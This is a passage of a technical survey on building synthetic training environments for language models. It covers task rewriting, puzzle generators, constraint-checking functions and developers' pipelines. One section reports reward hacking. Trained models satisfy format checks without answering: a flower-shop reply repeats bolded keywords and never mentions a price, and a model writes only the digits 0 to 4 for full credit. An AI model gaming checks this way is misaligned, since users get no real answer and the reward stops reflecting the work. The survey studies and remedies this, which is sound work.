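Both SETA and Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, make new tasks by rewriting existing ones to suit the model in training. Wu and colleagues measure the model's pass rate p on a task and consider making the task harder, making it easier or varying it at the same difficulty. For each option they predict a new pass rate p′, assuming that a harder version lowers it by 0.25 and an easier one raises it by 0.25, with smaller shifts if the rewrite also moves to neighbouring skills. Each option then gets the score

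F = exp(−(p′ − 0.5)² / 0.08),

which is highest when the model should succeed half the time. A task the model always solves scores 0.46 if made harder and 0.04 if merely varied, so the pipeline makes it harder.

The shift of 0.25 is an assumption. SETA measured similar rewrites by the share of tests that the small model Qwen3-8B passes. Easier versions raised the median pass rate from 6% to 38%, and 77% of them changed the rate in the intended direction. Harder versions lowered the median from 83% to 69%, and only 60% of them changed the rate as intended. Making a task easier seems more reliable than making it harder.

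A harder version of a task needs updated tests as well as a new instruction. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, the original task asks for a script that writes plain-text summaries of log files, and the harder version asks for JSON, a structured data format. With the old tests, an agent that followed the new instruction would score 0 and one that ignored it and wrote plain text would score 1, so training on the task would teach the agent to disregard what the user asked for. Another case adds the requirement that a merged contact list be sorted alphabetically by email address. Old tests that did not check the order would accept an unsorted list.

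A task's input files must also match its instruction, solution and tests. For example, a chess task gives the agent a game with one illegal move, 15. Kf9, which it must correct to 15. Kf1. Those moves appear in the game file, the instruction, the solution and the tests, so using a new game means changing all four. An easier version of a task may also need a new container. One task in the set originally required a running logging service, and the simplified version replaces it with fixed files.

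Wu and colleagues therefore have the model rewrite the instruction, files, reference solution, tests and container in one step. Their prompt forbids changing only the instruction and requires the instruction to state everything the tests check. The pipeline then builds the container and keeps the task only if the reference solution earns a reward of 1. They exported 100 tasks this way, so they have not yet shown that the method works at the scale of the other pipelines.

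Shen and colleagues documented a failure that this last check would not catch. A rewritten task asked for a script that archives project folders and writes a report with counts of the projects "successfully archived" and skipped. The test required the key `archived_successfully`, which the instruction did not specify, and all five attempts by GPT-5.4 wrote `successfully_archived`. They also failed on three other unstated names and values. The reference solution passed because the same agent had written both the solution and the test. When Shen and colleagues asked that agent to review its own instruction for ambiguity, it consistently missed such gaps.

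### Real code against control

Li and colleagues argue in their survey that inventing tasks from scratch allows more flexibility and breadth than starting from real-world material. Invented tasks do cover a broader range of topics, but there are not yet more of them. Scale-SWE, which is built from real-world material, has about seven times as many tasks as Ivison and colleagues' invented set.

Ivison and colleagues measure breadth with a balance score, exp(H)/N, where N is the number of categories and H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the shares pᵢ. Multiplying the score by N gives the number of equally common categories that would be just as varied. Across nine domains, that number is 9.0 for their own set, 4.3 for *Endless Terminals* and 1.3 for *SWE-smith*, where 95% of the tasks are software engineering. The comparison favours their set because they drew its tasks evenly from the same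 nine domains, but the gap is too wide for that to be the only reason.

Unlike sampled tasks, mined tasks come with code as large and untidy as real code and a reference solution that people have reviewed. Ivison and colleagues expect their own method to struggle with large codebases, which a model can't easily invent. However, the merged fix is public, so a model may remember it, just as it may remember the facts in mined data.

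Someone training an agent to maintain software should start with changes mined from a project's history and focus on the fail-to-pass tests, which are few and often written by a model. Server administration and data processing have little history to mine, so invented tasks are the practical choice. Basing these tasks on answered questions makes their subjects more realistic, but a model still writes the tests, so they need as much checking as those for fully invented tasks.

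## Writing puzzle generators with built-in answer checks

Puzzles such as Sudoku, sorting a list or finding a route through a graph need no database, container or tools. The model reads the puzzle, reasons in text and gives one answer, so the whole environment fits in a short program called a procedural generator. The program takes a seed (a number that fixes its random choices) and one or more difficulty settings, and returns a puzzle and a way to check answers. The same seed and settings always produce the same puzzle, and a new seed produces a new one. One program can therefore supply as many puzzles of its type as training can use, but a mistake in it can affect all of them.

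### A subset-sum puzzle

In a subset-sum puzzle, the solver gets a list of numbers and has to pick some that add up to a target. This generator simplifies an example by Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Build the Environment*:

```python
def make_puzzle(seed, difficulty):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    n = 8 + 4 * difficulty
    k = rng.randint(2, n // 2)
    planted = [rng.randint(1, 50) for _ in range(k)]
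    others = [rng.randint(1, 50) for _ in range(n - k)]
    numbers = planted + others
    rng.shuffle(numbers)
    return numbers, sum(planted)

def score(answer, numbers, target):
    if not answer or sum(answer) != target:
        return 0
    not_available = Counter(answer) - Counter(numbers)
    return 0 if not_available else 1
```

The list has eight numbers at difficulty 0, and each further level adds four. For example, the program might draw 7, 12 and 23 as the planted solution, then 5, 18, 30, 37 and 44 to fill the list. After the program shuffles the numbers, the model receives the list 18, 7, 44, 30, 12, 5, 37, 23 and the target 42.

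A generator that chooses the solution first and builds the puzzle around it guarantees that a solution exists, without having to solve the puzzle. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) often uses this construction in its 400 environments. Its Sudoku generator starts from a complete grid, shuffles it in ways that keep it valid and then blanks some cells. For a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits every point of a graph once, the generator draws the route first and then adds misleading connections. For calculus, it picks a function, differentiates it and asks the model to recover the original. Programs can differentiate routinely, but a randomly chosen function may have no antiderivative that can be written with standard functions.

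An exact solver is another source of correct labels. The list above allows 255 non-empty selections, and a program that tries them all finds five that add up to 42:

- 5 + 37
- 12 + 30
- 5 + 7 + 30
- 7 + 12 + 23
- 5 + 7 + 12 + 18

A solver can also prove that a puzzle has no answer, which planting cannot do. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) needs such proofs because it trains models to recognise unsolvable problems. For the arithmetic game Game24, its program tries every possible expression, using exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. Trying every possibility soon becomes too slow for larger puzzles. At difficulty 10, the subset-sum list has 48 numbers, which gives about 280 trillion possible selections. A better algorithm can solve subset-sum quickly when the numbers are small, but many puzzles have no known fast method.

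The `score` function checks that the submitted numbers add up to the target and that the list contains each one at least as many times as the answer uses it. It needs neither the planted solution nor a solver. Without the second check, a model could pass with 21 + 21, or with 12 + 12 + 18, which uses the 12 twice.

### When several answers are right

A grader that compared answers with the stored solution 7, 12, 23 would reject four of the five correct selections. The two-number solutions are probably the easiest to find, so every attempt in a group could be correct and still score 0.

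Sudoku can have the same problem, even in a very small puzzle. Here is a complete 4×4 grid, in which every row, column and 2×2 box contains the digits 1 to 4, and a puzzle made from it by blanking four cells:

```text
1 2 3 4        _ 2 _ 4
3 4 1 2        _ 4 _ 2
2 1 4 3        2 1 4 3
4 3 2 1        4 3 2 1
```

The first two rows can be 1 2 3 4 and 3 4 1 2, as in the original, or 3 2 1 4 and 1 4 3 2. Both versions obey every rule. To guarantee a single answer, a generator has to run a solver each time it blanks a cell and put the digit back if a second solution appears.

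People who choose puzzles one at a time can also overlook second solutions. *SymStep* (2026) presents a benchmark of fourteen logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out which attributes belong together. A program that checked for uniqueness found two valid solutions to each of two puzzles in the original selection.

A rule checker can accept any of several right answers, but it has to include all the rules. A Sudoku checker must confirm that the solver kept the given digits, as the algorithm in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) does. If it checked only rows, columns and boxes, a model could memorise the complete grid above and submit it for every 4×4 puzzle. Some properties are harder to write as rules. For example, a model may satisfy the checker for a hidden-pattern puzzle without finding the pattern.

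Another option is to ask for a value that doesn't depend on which solution the model finds, such as the number of selections that add up to 42. The answer is then 5, and the grader can compare the model's answer with a stored value, though the generator needs an exact solver to compute that value.

Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, store each answer in a single standard form, such as a set in alphabetical order. In supervised training, a model learns to predict one stored text, so without a standard form it would also have to predict which of several equivalent forms was stored. Their scorers still accept any valid answer.

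### The collections and their difficulty settings

Several large collections appeared in 2025. *Reasoning Gym*, by Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), provides over 100 generators for subjects such as algebra, logic, graphs and games. *SynLogic* (2025) covers 35 logic tasks, and its developers wrote a separate verifier for each. Enigmata has 36 families of puzzles. Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 environments by hand, including puzzles, mathematics and classic algorithms. Many come from programming contests, where people write a program that computes the answer. In these environments, the model has to work out the answer without running code, and the verifier runs the known program to check it.

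These collections contain errors despite their wide use. Before training on Enigmata for *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) had to correct invalid problems and remove some malformed task types, which left 35 of the 36 families.

Sileo and colleagues audited two other collections and confirmed serious defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and in nine SynLogic generators. One Reasoning Gym scorer gave full credit to any non-empty answer. The auditors had a competing collection and did not work blind, but they reproduced each failure by hand.

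Stojanovski and colleagues distinguish settings that make a puzzle harder, such as the number of points in a graph, from those that change its structure, such as the type of constraint, or only its wording. To test whether raising the difficulty gradually helps, they trained a model to spell words backwards. One version started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever its performance exceeded 70% over 20 training steps. It learned faster and ended with a better score than a version that saw all lengths from the start.

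Zeng and colleagues give every environment a single difficulty level d, starting at 0. For example, the Hamiltonian path has d + 3 points, and the list to sort has roughly 3 × 1.1ᵈ numbers. They design the levels so that anyone who can solve a harder puzzle can also solve the easier ones. When the model gets at least 90% of attempts right at the highest level in use, the maximum rises by one. The generator draws from at most four levels, so a model that has reached level 6 practises on levels 3 to 6.

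This threshold looks high, because at a pass rate of 90%, all eight attempts in a group succeed about 43% of the time, and the model learns nothing from such a group under GRPO. The trainer discards these groups and draws new puzzles, which takes extra computing time. Even so, adaptive levels worked better than fixed ranges in two case studies, on sorting and multiplication. The model soon solved everything and stopped learning when it trained only on levels 0 and 1, while most puzzles in the range from 0 to 100 were too hard or too easy to be useful. When Zeng and colleagues trained on 256 environments together, the model's level after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12 depending on the environment, so no single range would have suited them all. They also cite InternBootcamp, another collection from 2025, where training on fixed difficulty stopped helping early.

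Some of their puzzles give partial credit. For sorting, the reward is (x/N)¹⁰, where x is the number of correct positions out of N, so 8 out of 10 earns 0.11. Counting problems use a similar formula, in which an answer of 95 earns 0.60 when the true count is 100. Partial credit seems less justified for counting, because a guess can be close without any correct reasoning.

Adding new kinds of puzzle helped more than adding puzzles of the same kind. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Accuracy on the 50 unseen environments rose with each larger training set, even though a single generator could already produce unlimited puzzles. For visual reasoning, *TRON* (2026) has since introduced a larger set of 520 environments that draw images and adjust their own difficulty.

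### Letting a model write the generator

Zeng and colleagues tried to have leading models write their environments but gave up. The models wrote ambiguous instructions, unreliable generators and verifiers that were prone to errors on unusual answers. They also struggled to design puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check.

Other projects give the model a smaller part of the work or accept some errors. *PuzzleClone* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) translates existing puzzles into formal specifications, then uses a program to vary the variables and constraints, producing over 83,000 puzzles. In *AutoLogi* (2025), a strong model writes both the puzzles and the functions that check the answers, and about 3% of the checks' results were wrong.

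Shi and colleagues have a model write complete generators, test each one and reuse it for many puzzles. In their system, EvoEnv, the model that writes the generators also trains on them. The reward comes from running the accepted code, which the model can't change later, so the process isn't circular. The method works because writing a short program is often easier than doing the same calculation in text. A 4-billion-parameter model may write a correct sorting function and still make mistakes when sorting 30 numbers itself.

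The model starts from ten example environments, including sorting, subset-sum and finding the bridges in a graph. Each new program then has to pass five layers of automatic tests:

1. The code has the required class and functions.
2. It runs on several seeds and difficulty levels.
3. The same seed gives the same puzzle and answer.
4. Different seeds and levels give different puzzles.
5. The scorer accepts the reference answer and rejects altered or malformed ones, and the function that reads the model's reply doesn't leak the reference.

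The fifth layer checks one half of the minimum condition and adds some wrong answers. None of the layers can verify that the program computes what the instruction specifies. When Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 examine 79 environments that had passed all five, it reported bugs in 35. To catch such bugs, EvoEnv has the training model review each program three times and rejects the program if any review finds a likely bug.

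The model then attempts eight puzzles from the new generator. If it solves none or all of them, EvoEnv discards the generator. This also removes some good ones, since a generator whose puzzles the model solves 5% of the time has a 66% chance of eight failures. The model earns a reward for writing a generator with a suitable pass rate a:

Q = exp(−(a − 0.3)² / (2σ²)),

where σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the pass rate moves away from 0.3. Two successes out of eight therefore earn more than seven. Wu and colleagues aimed for a pass rate of one half, but Shi and colleagues chose 0.3 because the solver improves and would soon find the puzzles too easy. An added reward for novelty compares both the instruction and the code with earlier generators, so that a new story around old code counts for little.

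In 100 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter model produced 840 accepted environments, but many were similar. Of these environments, 68% involved number theory, and sorting them by type of task gave 45 distinct groups.

### From puzzles to small games

The same approach can produce games in which the agent makes a series of moves. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts with a theme, which a model expands into a description of the goals, rules and rewards. The model turns the description into a structured specification, and coding agents then write separate code for the rules, for what the player can see, and for presenting this as text or images. Developers can therefore hide part of the map or change the story without changing the rules. Some of the games use deliberately misleading wording. For example, poison may restore health, and the agent has to learn this by playing.

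The coding agents also write a level generator, which plays the same role as the seed and difficulty settings in a puzzle, and a validator. The validator checks properties of each level, such as whether the player can reach the goal. It also calculates the highest possible reward for the level, which Zhang and colleagues use to put scores from different games on one scale. If the calculated reward is too high, every player's score looks worse than it is.

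A game has to pass three tests, and 65 of 100 themes produced one that did. A simple agent first plays the game to find crashes, and the validator then checks several generated levels. Finally, a weaker and a stronger model play it. If the weaker one consistently scores higher, Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward is close to random and drop the game. The last test can miss a flaw that lets players score without following the rules, because the stronger model may be better at exploiting it.

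Generating a game costs $4.12 on average. Zhang and colleagues selected 36 games with 358 levels and used them to compare methods for improving agents. Most of the methods rewrite an agent's prompts or code. The results don't show whether reinforcement learning on such games improves a model.

### Effects on mathematics and reasoning scores

Stojanovski and colleagues trained two small models on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry puzzles. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 48.5% to 58.2% and Llama-3.2-3B from 45.1% to 46.2%. On the easier GSM8K word problems, both gained 0.5 points, less than the standard error. The researchers did not train comparison models on other data. Since the reward included a bonus for formatting, some of Qwen's gain on MATH may come from formatting its answers as expected.

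Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose earlier reinforcement learning had stopped producing gains and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score over six tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training added only 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing. But the model had already learned most of what the old data could teach, so almost any new data might have done better. In a fairer comparison, they took a model that had never had reinforcement learning for reasoning and trained one copy on the environments and another on 103,000 mathematics problems. Training on the environments gave an average score about 2 points higher, with most of the advantage outside mathematics.

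Shi and colleagues tested three stronger models against four kinds of training. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks, mostly competition mathematics:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| Fixed set of mathematics problems | 45.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| Problems the model writes and labels itself | 47.8 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
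| Environments by Zeng and colleagues | 50.3 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| Generators the model writes (EvoEnv) | 53.1 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

EvoEnv was the only method that improved all three models. The hand-written environments lowered the scores of the two stronger ones, which suggests that gains on a 1.5-billion-parameter model may not carry over to stronger models. But EvoEnv's margins are small, and about 60% of the gain for Qwen3-4B-Thinking comes from three benchmarks that Shi and colleagues ran only once. They averaged the other five over 16 runs. Both parts of the generator's reward seem to matter. The same model's average gain fell from 2.4 points to 0.5 without the part for validity and difficulty, and to 0.6 without the part for novelty.

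Puzzles can also serve as examples for supervised training, which costs less than reinforcement learning. Sileo and colleagues replaced a fifth of a 3-billion-parameter model's training text with puzzles and compared it with the same model trained without them. Puzzles from Reasoning Gym raised the score on DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, from 33.1 to 39.2, but lowered the score on a set of algorithmic reasoning tasks from 43.6 to 40.7. SynLogic's puzzles changed the DROP score little and lowered the algorithmic score to 41.6. Sileo and colleagues' own collection of 50 generators raised the DROP score to 41.7 and the algorithmic score to 45.3. They credit its short answers and carefully adjusted difficulty, though they both designed the collection and ran the comparison.

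## Writing check functions for instructions and formats

Many requests set conditions on the form of a reply, such as "answer in exactly three bullet points" or "do not use the letter e". Researchers call these conditions constraints, and a few lines of code can test many of them. As with puzzles, the grader can be a short function that reads the reply:

```python
def three_bullets(reply):
    return sum(line.startswith("* ") for line in reply.splitlines()) == 3

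def no_letter_e(reply):
    return "e" not in reply.lower()
```

The first function rejects a list that uses hyphens as bullets. The second accepts an empty reply, as does any check for a prohibition or an upper limit. A task with only these kinds of constraints therefore violates R(E₀) = 0, which is half of the minimum condition.

### Hand-written checks in IFEval

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark built from 25 types of constraint that a simple program can test. The types cover keywords, length, language, letter case, punctuation and layout. Many instructions specify the marks the code checks for, such as an asterisk before each bullet point or double angle brackets around a title.

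Attaching constraints to requests at random produces contradictions, such as a request for five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. Zhou and colleagues attached one to three constraints to each request and had a model remove illogical prompts and reword the rest. They then checked and edited each prompt by hand, which gave them 541 prompts.

Literal checks still reject some correct replies. Suppose a prompt requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold. The extra asterisks break the text match. IFEval therefore reports two scores. The strict score tests the reply as written. The loose score also tests seven altered versions, made by deleting the asterisks, the first line, the last line or a combination of these, and accepts the reply if any version passes. Deleting lines can make the check accept replies that break the rules, because an overlong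 reply may meet a word limit once its first line is gone. In 2023 GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts on the strict score and 79.3% on the loose one.

### How AutoIF writes and filters checks

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, had a model write both the constraints and the checks. Alibaba used their method, AutoIF, in training its Qwen2-Instruct models. It has five steps:

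1. People write a small set of seed constraints, and a model produces many variations. The prompt asks for constraints on format that a Python function can easily test.
2. For each constraint, the model repeatedly writes a function named `evaluate` and three test cases. A test case is a sample reply with the verdict that the function should return.
3. A program runs every function on every test case. It drops functions that don't run, functions that are right on half of the cases or fewer, and cases that half of the functions or more get wrong. A constraint survives if it still has at least one function and one test case.
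4. The model translates each function back into an instruction in words. A small classifier compares this with the original instruction, and the pipeline drops the pair if they contradict each other. About 15% of pairs fail.
5. The pipeline attaches each constraint to 16 real user requests and samples eight replies to each. It keeps replies that pass more than half of the functions, and the model then scores how well each one answers the request. AutoIF discards anything below 8 out of 10.

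The fifth step removes impossible combinations, such as a news article in two words. Between 26% and 34% of the samples passed this final scoring, depending on the model that did the writing.

Training on the filtered data raised Qwen2-7B's loose IFEval score from 43.6% to 46.6%. Without any of the filters, the gain was 0.8 points instead of 3.0. Removing only the third step lowered the score by 1.6 points, and removing only the back-translation lowered it by 0.8.

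Some wrong functions still survive. Dong and colleagues print five examples from their data, and at least two are faulty. The check for "under twenty words" accepts exactly twenty. Another is meant to check that a five-line verse rhymes AABBA, but it compares only the last character of each line and looks for the pattern AAABB. The poem printed beside it does not rhyme AABBA, but it passes because its first three lines end in commas and its last two in full stops. A real limerick without punctuation would normally fail, because its third and fourth lines rhyme and usually end in the same letter.

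The filters probably missed this because the same model wrote the functions, the test cases and the back-translations. The third step also has a low threshold, so a function can stay even if it is wrong on almost half of the cases. Dong and colleagues found that a stricter threshold for instructions left less data but produced better models.

### At most 50 words, in valid JSON

Correct code can also disagree with other correct code, because everyday terms such as "word" have no single definition. Suppose a customer asks for a shop's refund policy "in at most 50 words, in valid JSON". Here are two reasonable checks:

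```python
def check_a(reply):
    try:
        json.loads(reply)
    except ValueError:
        return 0
    return int(len(reply.split()) <= 50)

def check_b(reply):
    found = re.search(r"\{.*\}", reply, re.DOTALL)
    if not found:
        return 0
    try:
        data = json.loads(found.group())
    except ValueError:
        return 0
    text = " ".join(str(value) for value in data.values())
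    return int(len(re.findall(r"\w+", text)) <= 50)
```

`check_a` requires the whole reply to be JSON and counts everything between spaces as a word. `check_b` looks for a JSON object anywhere in the reply and counts runs of letters and digits in its values, ignoring the field names. They disagree on each of these replies:

| Reply | `check_a` | `check_b` |
|---|---|---|
| An object on one line with 47 words, four of them hyphenated like "in-store" | 1 | 0 |
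| An object with one field and 48 plain words, with each brace on its own line | 0 | 1 |
| A short object inside a code fence (the marks that set off code in a chat) | 0 | 1 |
| A short object followed by "I hope this helps!" | 0 | 1 |
| A JSON list of two short sentences | 1 | 0 |
| An object that lists 60 colours without any spaces | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, `check_a` counts the two braces and the field name as words, which makes 51. In the fourth row, `check_b` would still accept the reply if the text after the object ran to 500 words. Hyphens also determine whether one of Dong and colleagues' examples, a description of databases in "exactly 20 words", has the required length. It contains "non-key", so it has 20 words by the first method of counting and 21 by the second.

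Both functions fail on Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so a long paragraph may count as only a few words. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a benchmark in Chinese and English, has verification rules that allow for differences between the two languages.

AutoIF's majority vote would not reliably settle such disagreements. The three test cases may not include a code fence or a hyphen, and if they do, the vote selects whichever reading the model writes most often. Rewording the instruction works better: "Reply with one JSON object and nothing else. Its field `policy` must contain at most 50 words, separated by spaces." The check can then parse the whole reply as JSON and split only that field on spaces. A builder can find the remaining ambiguities by running two independently written checks on a few hundred sampled replies and reading the replies where the checks disagree.

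### Using the checks as rewards

Dong and colleagues used their checks to select training examples, and to pair passing replies with failing ones so that a model could learn to prefer the passing ones. Reinforcement learning uses the check itself as the reward. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, trained it this way on constraints that code can test. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's IFEval score rose only slightly, from 81.1 before the reinforcement-learning stage to 82.4 after it.

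To expand the training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 new constraints and their checks by hand, a set they call IFTrain, and added the 25 constraints from IFEval. They attached several constraints to each request and kept a list of pairs that contradict each other. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though the test prompts have no more than three.

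They also built IFBench, a benchmark with 58 constraints that do not appear in the training data. One, for example, requires twice as many statements as questions. People checked that each constraint suited its prompt. This table shows the gap between familiar and new constraints:

| Model | IFEval (constraints in the training set) | IFBench (new constraints) |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B before reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 25.5 |
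| Tülu 3 8B as released | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| The model in the first row, trained on IFTrain and IFEval constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base model, trained the same way | 87.8 | 53.7 |

Tülu's IFBench score rose by 19 points, so the training carries over to new constraints, but a gap of almost 48 points remains. The constraints' novelty explains only part of this gap, because Pyatkin and colleagues also chose difficult ones for IFBench.

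Other experiments, which used only IFEval's own constraint types, isolate the effect of novelty better. For example, a model trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested with limits of 1 to 20 scored consistently lower than one trained and tested on the same range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better. Leaving a whole category of constraints out of training lowered scores most for length and keywords, and barely affected them for letter case and layout. A builder should therefore vary the numbers in a constraint widely and cover many constraint types, instead of producing more prompts from a few templates.

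### Adding a judge for what code cannot test

*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides constraints into hard ones, which code can test (such as a word count), and soft ones, which need a judgement about meaning (such as whether a reply sounds friendly). Its 22,000 training instructions have an average of 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints are soft.

To create realistic combinations of constraints, Peng and colleagues start from an existing reply and have a model list constraints that it already meets. Each set should therefore have at least one reply that satisfies it, much like a puzzle built around a known solution. A script sets the length limits from the reply's actual length, because models count badly. A model then writes Python checks, but only for length, format and keywords. Peng and colleagues read these checks and found almost no errors. The restriction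 to three simple types is probably the main reason these checks were more reliable than AutoIF's rhyme check.

During training, the code returns 1 if the reply meets every hard constraint, and an LLM judge returns 1 if it meets every soft one. The reward is the average of the two. A model trained this way scored 84.5 on IFEval, compared with 81.7 when the judge assessed all the constraints and 74.7 with code alone. The judge ran on eight GPUs and took up about 80% of the time for each training step. A smaller judge needed only one GPU, but the trained model's score fell to 80.0.

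Peng and colleagues also tested how well each method picks the better of two replies. When the worse reply broke only hard constraints, model-written code chose correctly in 60.6% of cases and the judge in 31.5%. For soft constraints, the figures were 13.2% for code and 48.1% for the judge. The scores below one half are presumably due to equal verdicts on both replies counting as misses. Some researchers now test the verifiers separately. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) presents a benchmark for this with eight types of constraint on words and structure and two on meaning (tone and topic), which the researchers considered the least subjective.

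Several developers have since adopted the approach. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate version of a model trained for 1,400 steps on constraint checks in the style of IFEval and IFBench, and *K2-Horizon* also describes training a specialist in following instructions. *STAIF* (2026) trains on hard and soft constraints separately. *VISA* (2026) extends the method to instructions about images. Its agent attaches a verifier to each constraint as it writes the instruction, and the same verifier later provides the reward. This saves work, but a faulty verifier affects both the choice of data and the training.

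### Replies that pass without answering

Both JSON checks above return 1 for `{}`. A format check receives only the reply, so it gives the same score whether the reply answers the request, answers a different one or says nothing. In an extreme case from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit, in at least 972 words, with certain keywords and at least six highlighted passages. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never mentioned a price.

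In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of reward hacking in leading models. Asked for a reply with exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote little more than the digits 0 to 4 and received full credit. LLM judges rated the content 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 when the request had no constraint.

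Training on the checks makes this worse. Yoon and colleagues trained three small models in five configurations. On average, the share of IFBench prompts with all constraints met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the judges' rating of the content fell from 4.5 to 3.0. The smallest model's average reply shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Some loss is unavoidable because an awkward constraint can spoil a good answer. But the ratings also fell for prompts whose constraints the model had met before training, so the constraints alone can't explain the decline. No people rated the replies.

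*Instella-MoE Technical Report* credits its fixed checks with avoiding reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the intended task. Fixed checks remove the risk of a model fooling a learned scoring model, but the flower-shop reply earned the reward without doing that.

The simplest remedy is a line of code that rejects empty text. One of AutoIF's printed functions includes such a line, but the function would still accept a reply of five digits. Another remedy is to attach constraints to requests whose answers code can also check. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) reports results on MathIF, a benchmark of mathematics problems with added constraints, where a reply counts only if its answer is right and it meets every constraint. This second remedy seems the best option where it applies.

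For open-ended requests, Pyatkin and colleagues added a learned model that scores general quality. If a reply earns a positive reward V from the checks, its final reward is V + 1 when the quality score is above 7 and V − 0.5 otherwise. With this change, the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, recovered to 31.6 after having fallen from 33.5 to 21.3. But the IFBench score dropped from 44.6 to 30, only a few points above where it started.

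Yoon and colleagues avoid using a second model. Before training, the original model answers each request twice, once with the constraints and once without. A program calculates how probable each reply is, per token, as an answer to the request without the constraints, and the two values set a range. During training, a reply that earns some reward from the checks receives a bonus of 0.1 if its own probability falls within the range. A less probable reply keeps its reward without the bonus, and a more probable one gets no reward. The range has an upper limit because models can raise the probability by repeating themselves. When the researchers rewarded high probability without a limit, replies grew to 1,677 tokens and the rating of their content fell from 4.0 to 1.9.

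Even a bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group. If all eight attempts pass the checks and four get the bonus, those four get an advantage of about +1 and the others about −1. With this reward, the ratings stayed at 4.6 and the share of prompts with all constraints met rose to 34.6%, a gain less than half as large as with checks alone. Part of the extra gain from checks alone probably came from replies like the five digits. The method assumes that the original model answers the plain request well, so a weak starting model would set a poor standard.

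## What open-model developers report building

Most of the pipelines so far come from research projects that publish one method and test it on small models. Developers of large open models, whose weights anyone can download, combine many methods in one training run. Four describe their environments at length: DeepSeek in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the K2 Team in *K2-Horizon*, Reflection in its *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), and Xiaomi in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

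| | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | *K2-Horizon* | *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* | *MiMo-V2.6* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the world | An agent, with data it writes or finds online | Agents, from pull requests, invented databases, papers and question sites | Agents, outside vendors and open collections | Agents, vendors and open collections |
| Who writes the grader | The same agent | Usually the same agent; a second model reviews it | Usually the same agent; rubrics for office work | Agents; a fixed rule for security tasks |
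| Scale | 1,827 generated environments with 4,417 tasks | 38,000 coding tasks and 9,220 science tasks | Nearly one million tasks from all sources | "Thousands" of office environments |
| Main acceptance tests | Grader accepts the solution; one success in 100 attempts | Fail-to-pass; wrong answers score 0; a judge reads a solver's attempt | Solution passes and an empty attempt fails, repeatedly; attacks by an agent | Same test results over eight reruns; an audit of four attempts |
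| Released | Model | Models and the code of several pipelines | Model | About 7,000 tasks with graders, a small model and training code |

At DeepSeek, the K2 Team and Reflection, the agent that sets up an environment usually also writes its grader, so if the agent misreads the task, both can contain the same mistake. The developers differ mainly in how they guard against this.

### DeepSeek's recipe

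DeepSeek lists 85,267 agent tasks for reinforcement learning, but only 4,417 of them, about 5%, take place in generated environments. In the rest, the agent uses real tools to search the web (50,275 tasks), fix software (24,667) or solve problems by running code in a notebook (5,908).

An agent built the generated environments in these steps:

1. The agent receives a category, such as planning a travel itinerary, and a container with a command line and a search tool. It writes data or finds it online, and stores it in a database.
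2. It writes a set of tools for the database, each as a function.
3. It proposes a simple task and writes two Python functions, one that solves the task and one that checks a solution. The first function may call the tools and compute with their results, but it may not read the database directly. If the check rejects the solution, the agent changes either function until they agree.
4. The agent makes the task harder, updates both functions and repeats this several times. If the tools no longer suffice, it adds more.
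5. DeepSeek runs reinforcement learning on the tasks and keeps those that the model solves at least once in 100 attempts.

The solution may not read the database directly because the trained agent has only the tools. With direct access, a solution could succeed at a task that no agent could do. The repair loop in the same step offers weaker protection. When the two functions disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the agent repairing them can make them agree by loosening the check.

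DeepSeek prints one task in full, a three-day trip from Hangzhou. The agent has 14 tools that look up hotels, restaurants, sights, transport and weather, and one that submits the plan. The traveller doesn't want to repeat a city, hotel, restaurant or sight, and the limits for the second day depend on the price of the hotel. A check for that day could look like this:

```python
def day_two_ok(hotel, lunch, dinner, ticket):
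    best = max(lunch.rating, dinner.rating)
    worst = min(lunch.rating, dinner.rating)
    if hotel.price >= 800:
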